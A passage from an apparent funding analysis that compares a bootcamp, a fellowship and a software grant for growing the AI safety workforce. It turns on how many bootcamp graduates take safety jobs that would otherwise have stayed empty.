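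But the bootcamp's advantage depends on the estimate that it adds 15 people to safety, which may be far too high because few safety jobs are open to beginners. If its graduates mostly take jobs that other newcomers would have filled, the bootcamp might add only three people. Its net benefit at a ratio of 5 would then fall from 62 years to 2, far below the fellowship's. To beat the fellowship at that ratio, the bootcamp has to add at least seven people to safety.

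The software grant comes last at every ratio in the table. At a ratio of 5, it would have to save about three and a half times as much time to match the fellowship. It might still be the best choice if the fellowship already had enough money and the bootcamp's graduates could not find safety jobs.

The funder should therefore find out whether bootcamp graduates get safety jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. A pilot with 50 places would not settle this, because at that size the threshold is fewer than two people. Earlier bootcamps together have many more graduates, so the funder could survey those graduates and the organisations that hired them before awarding the grant.
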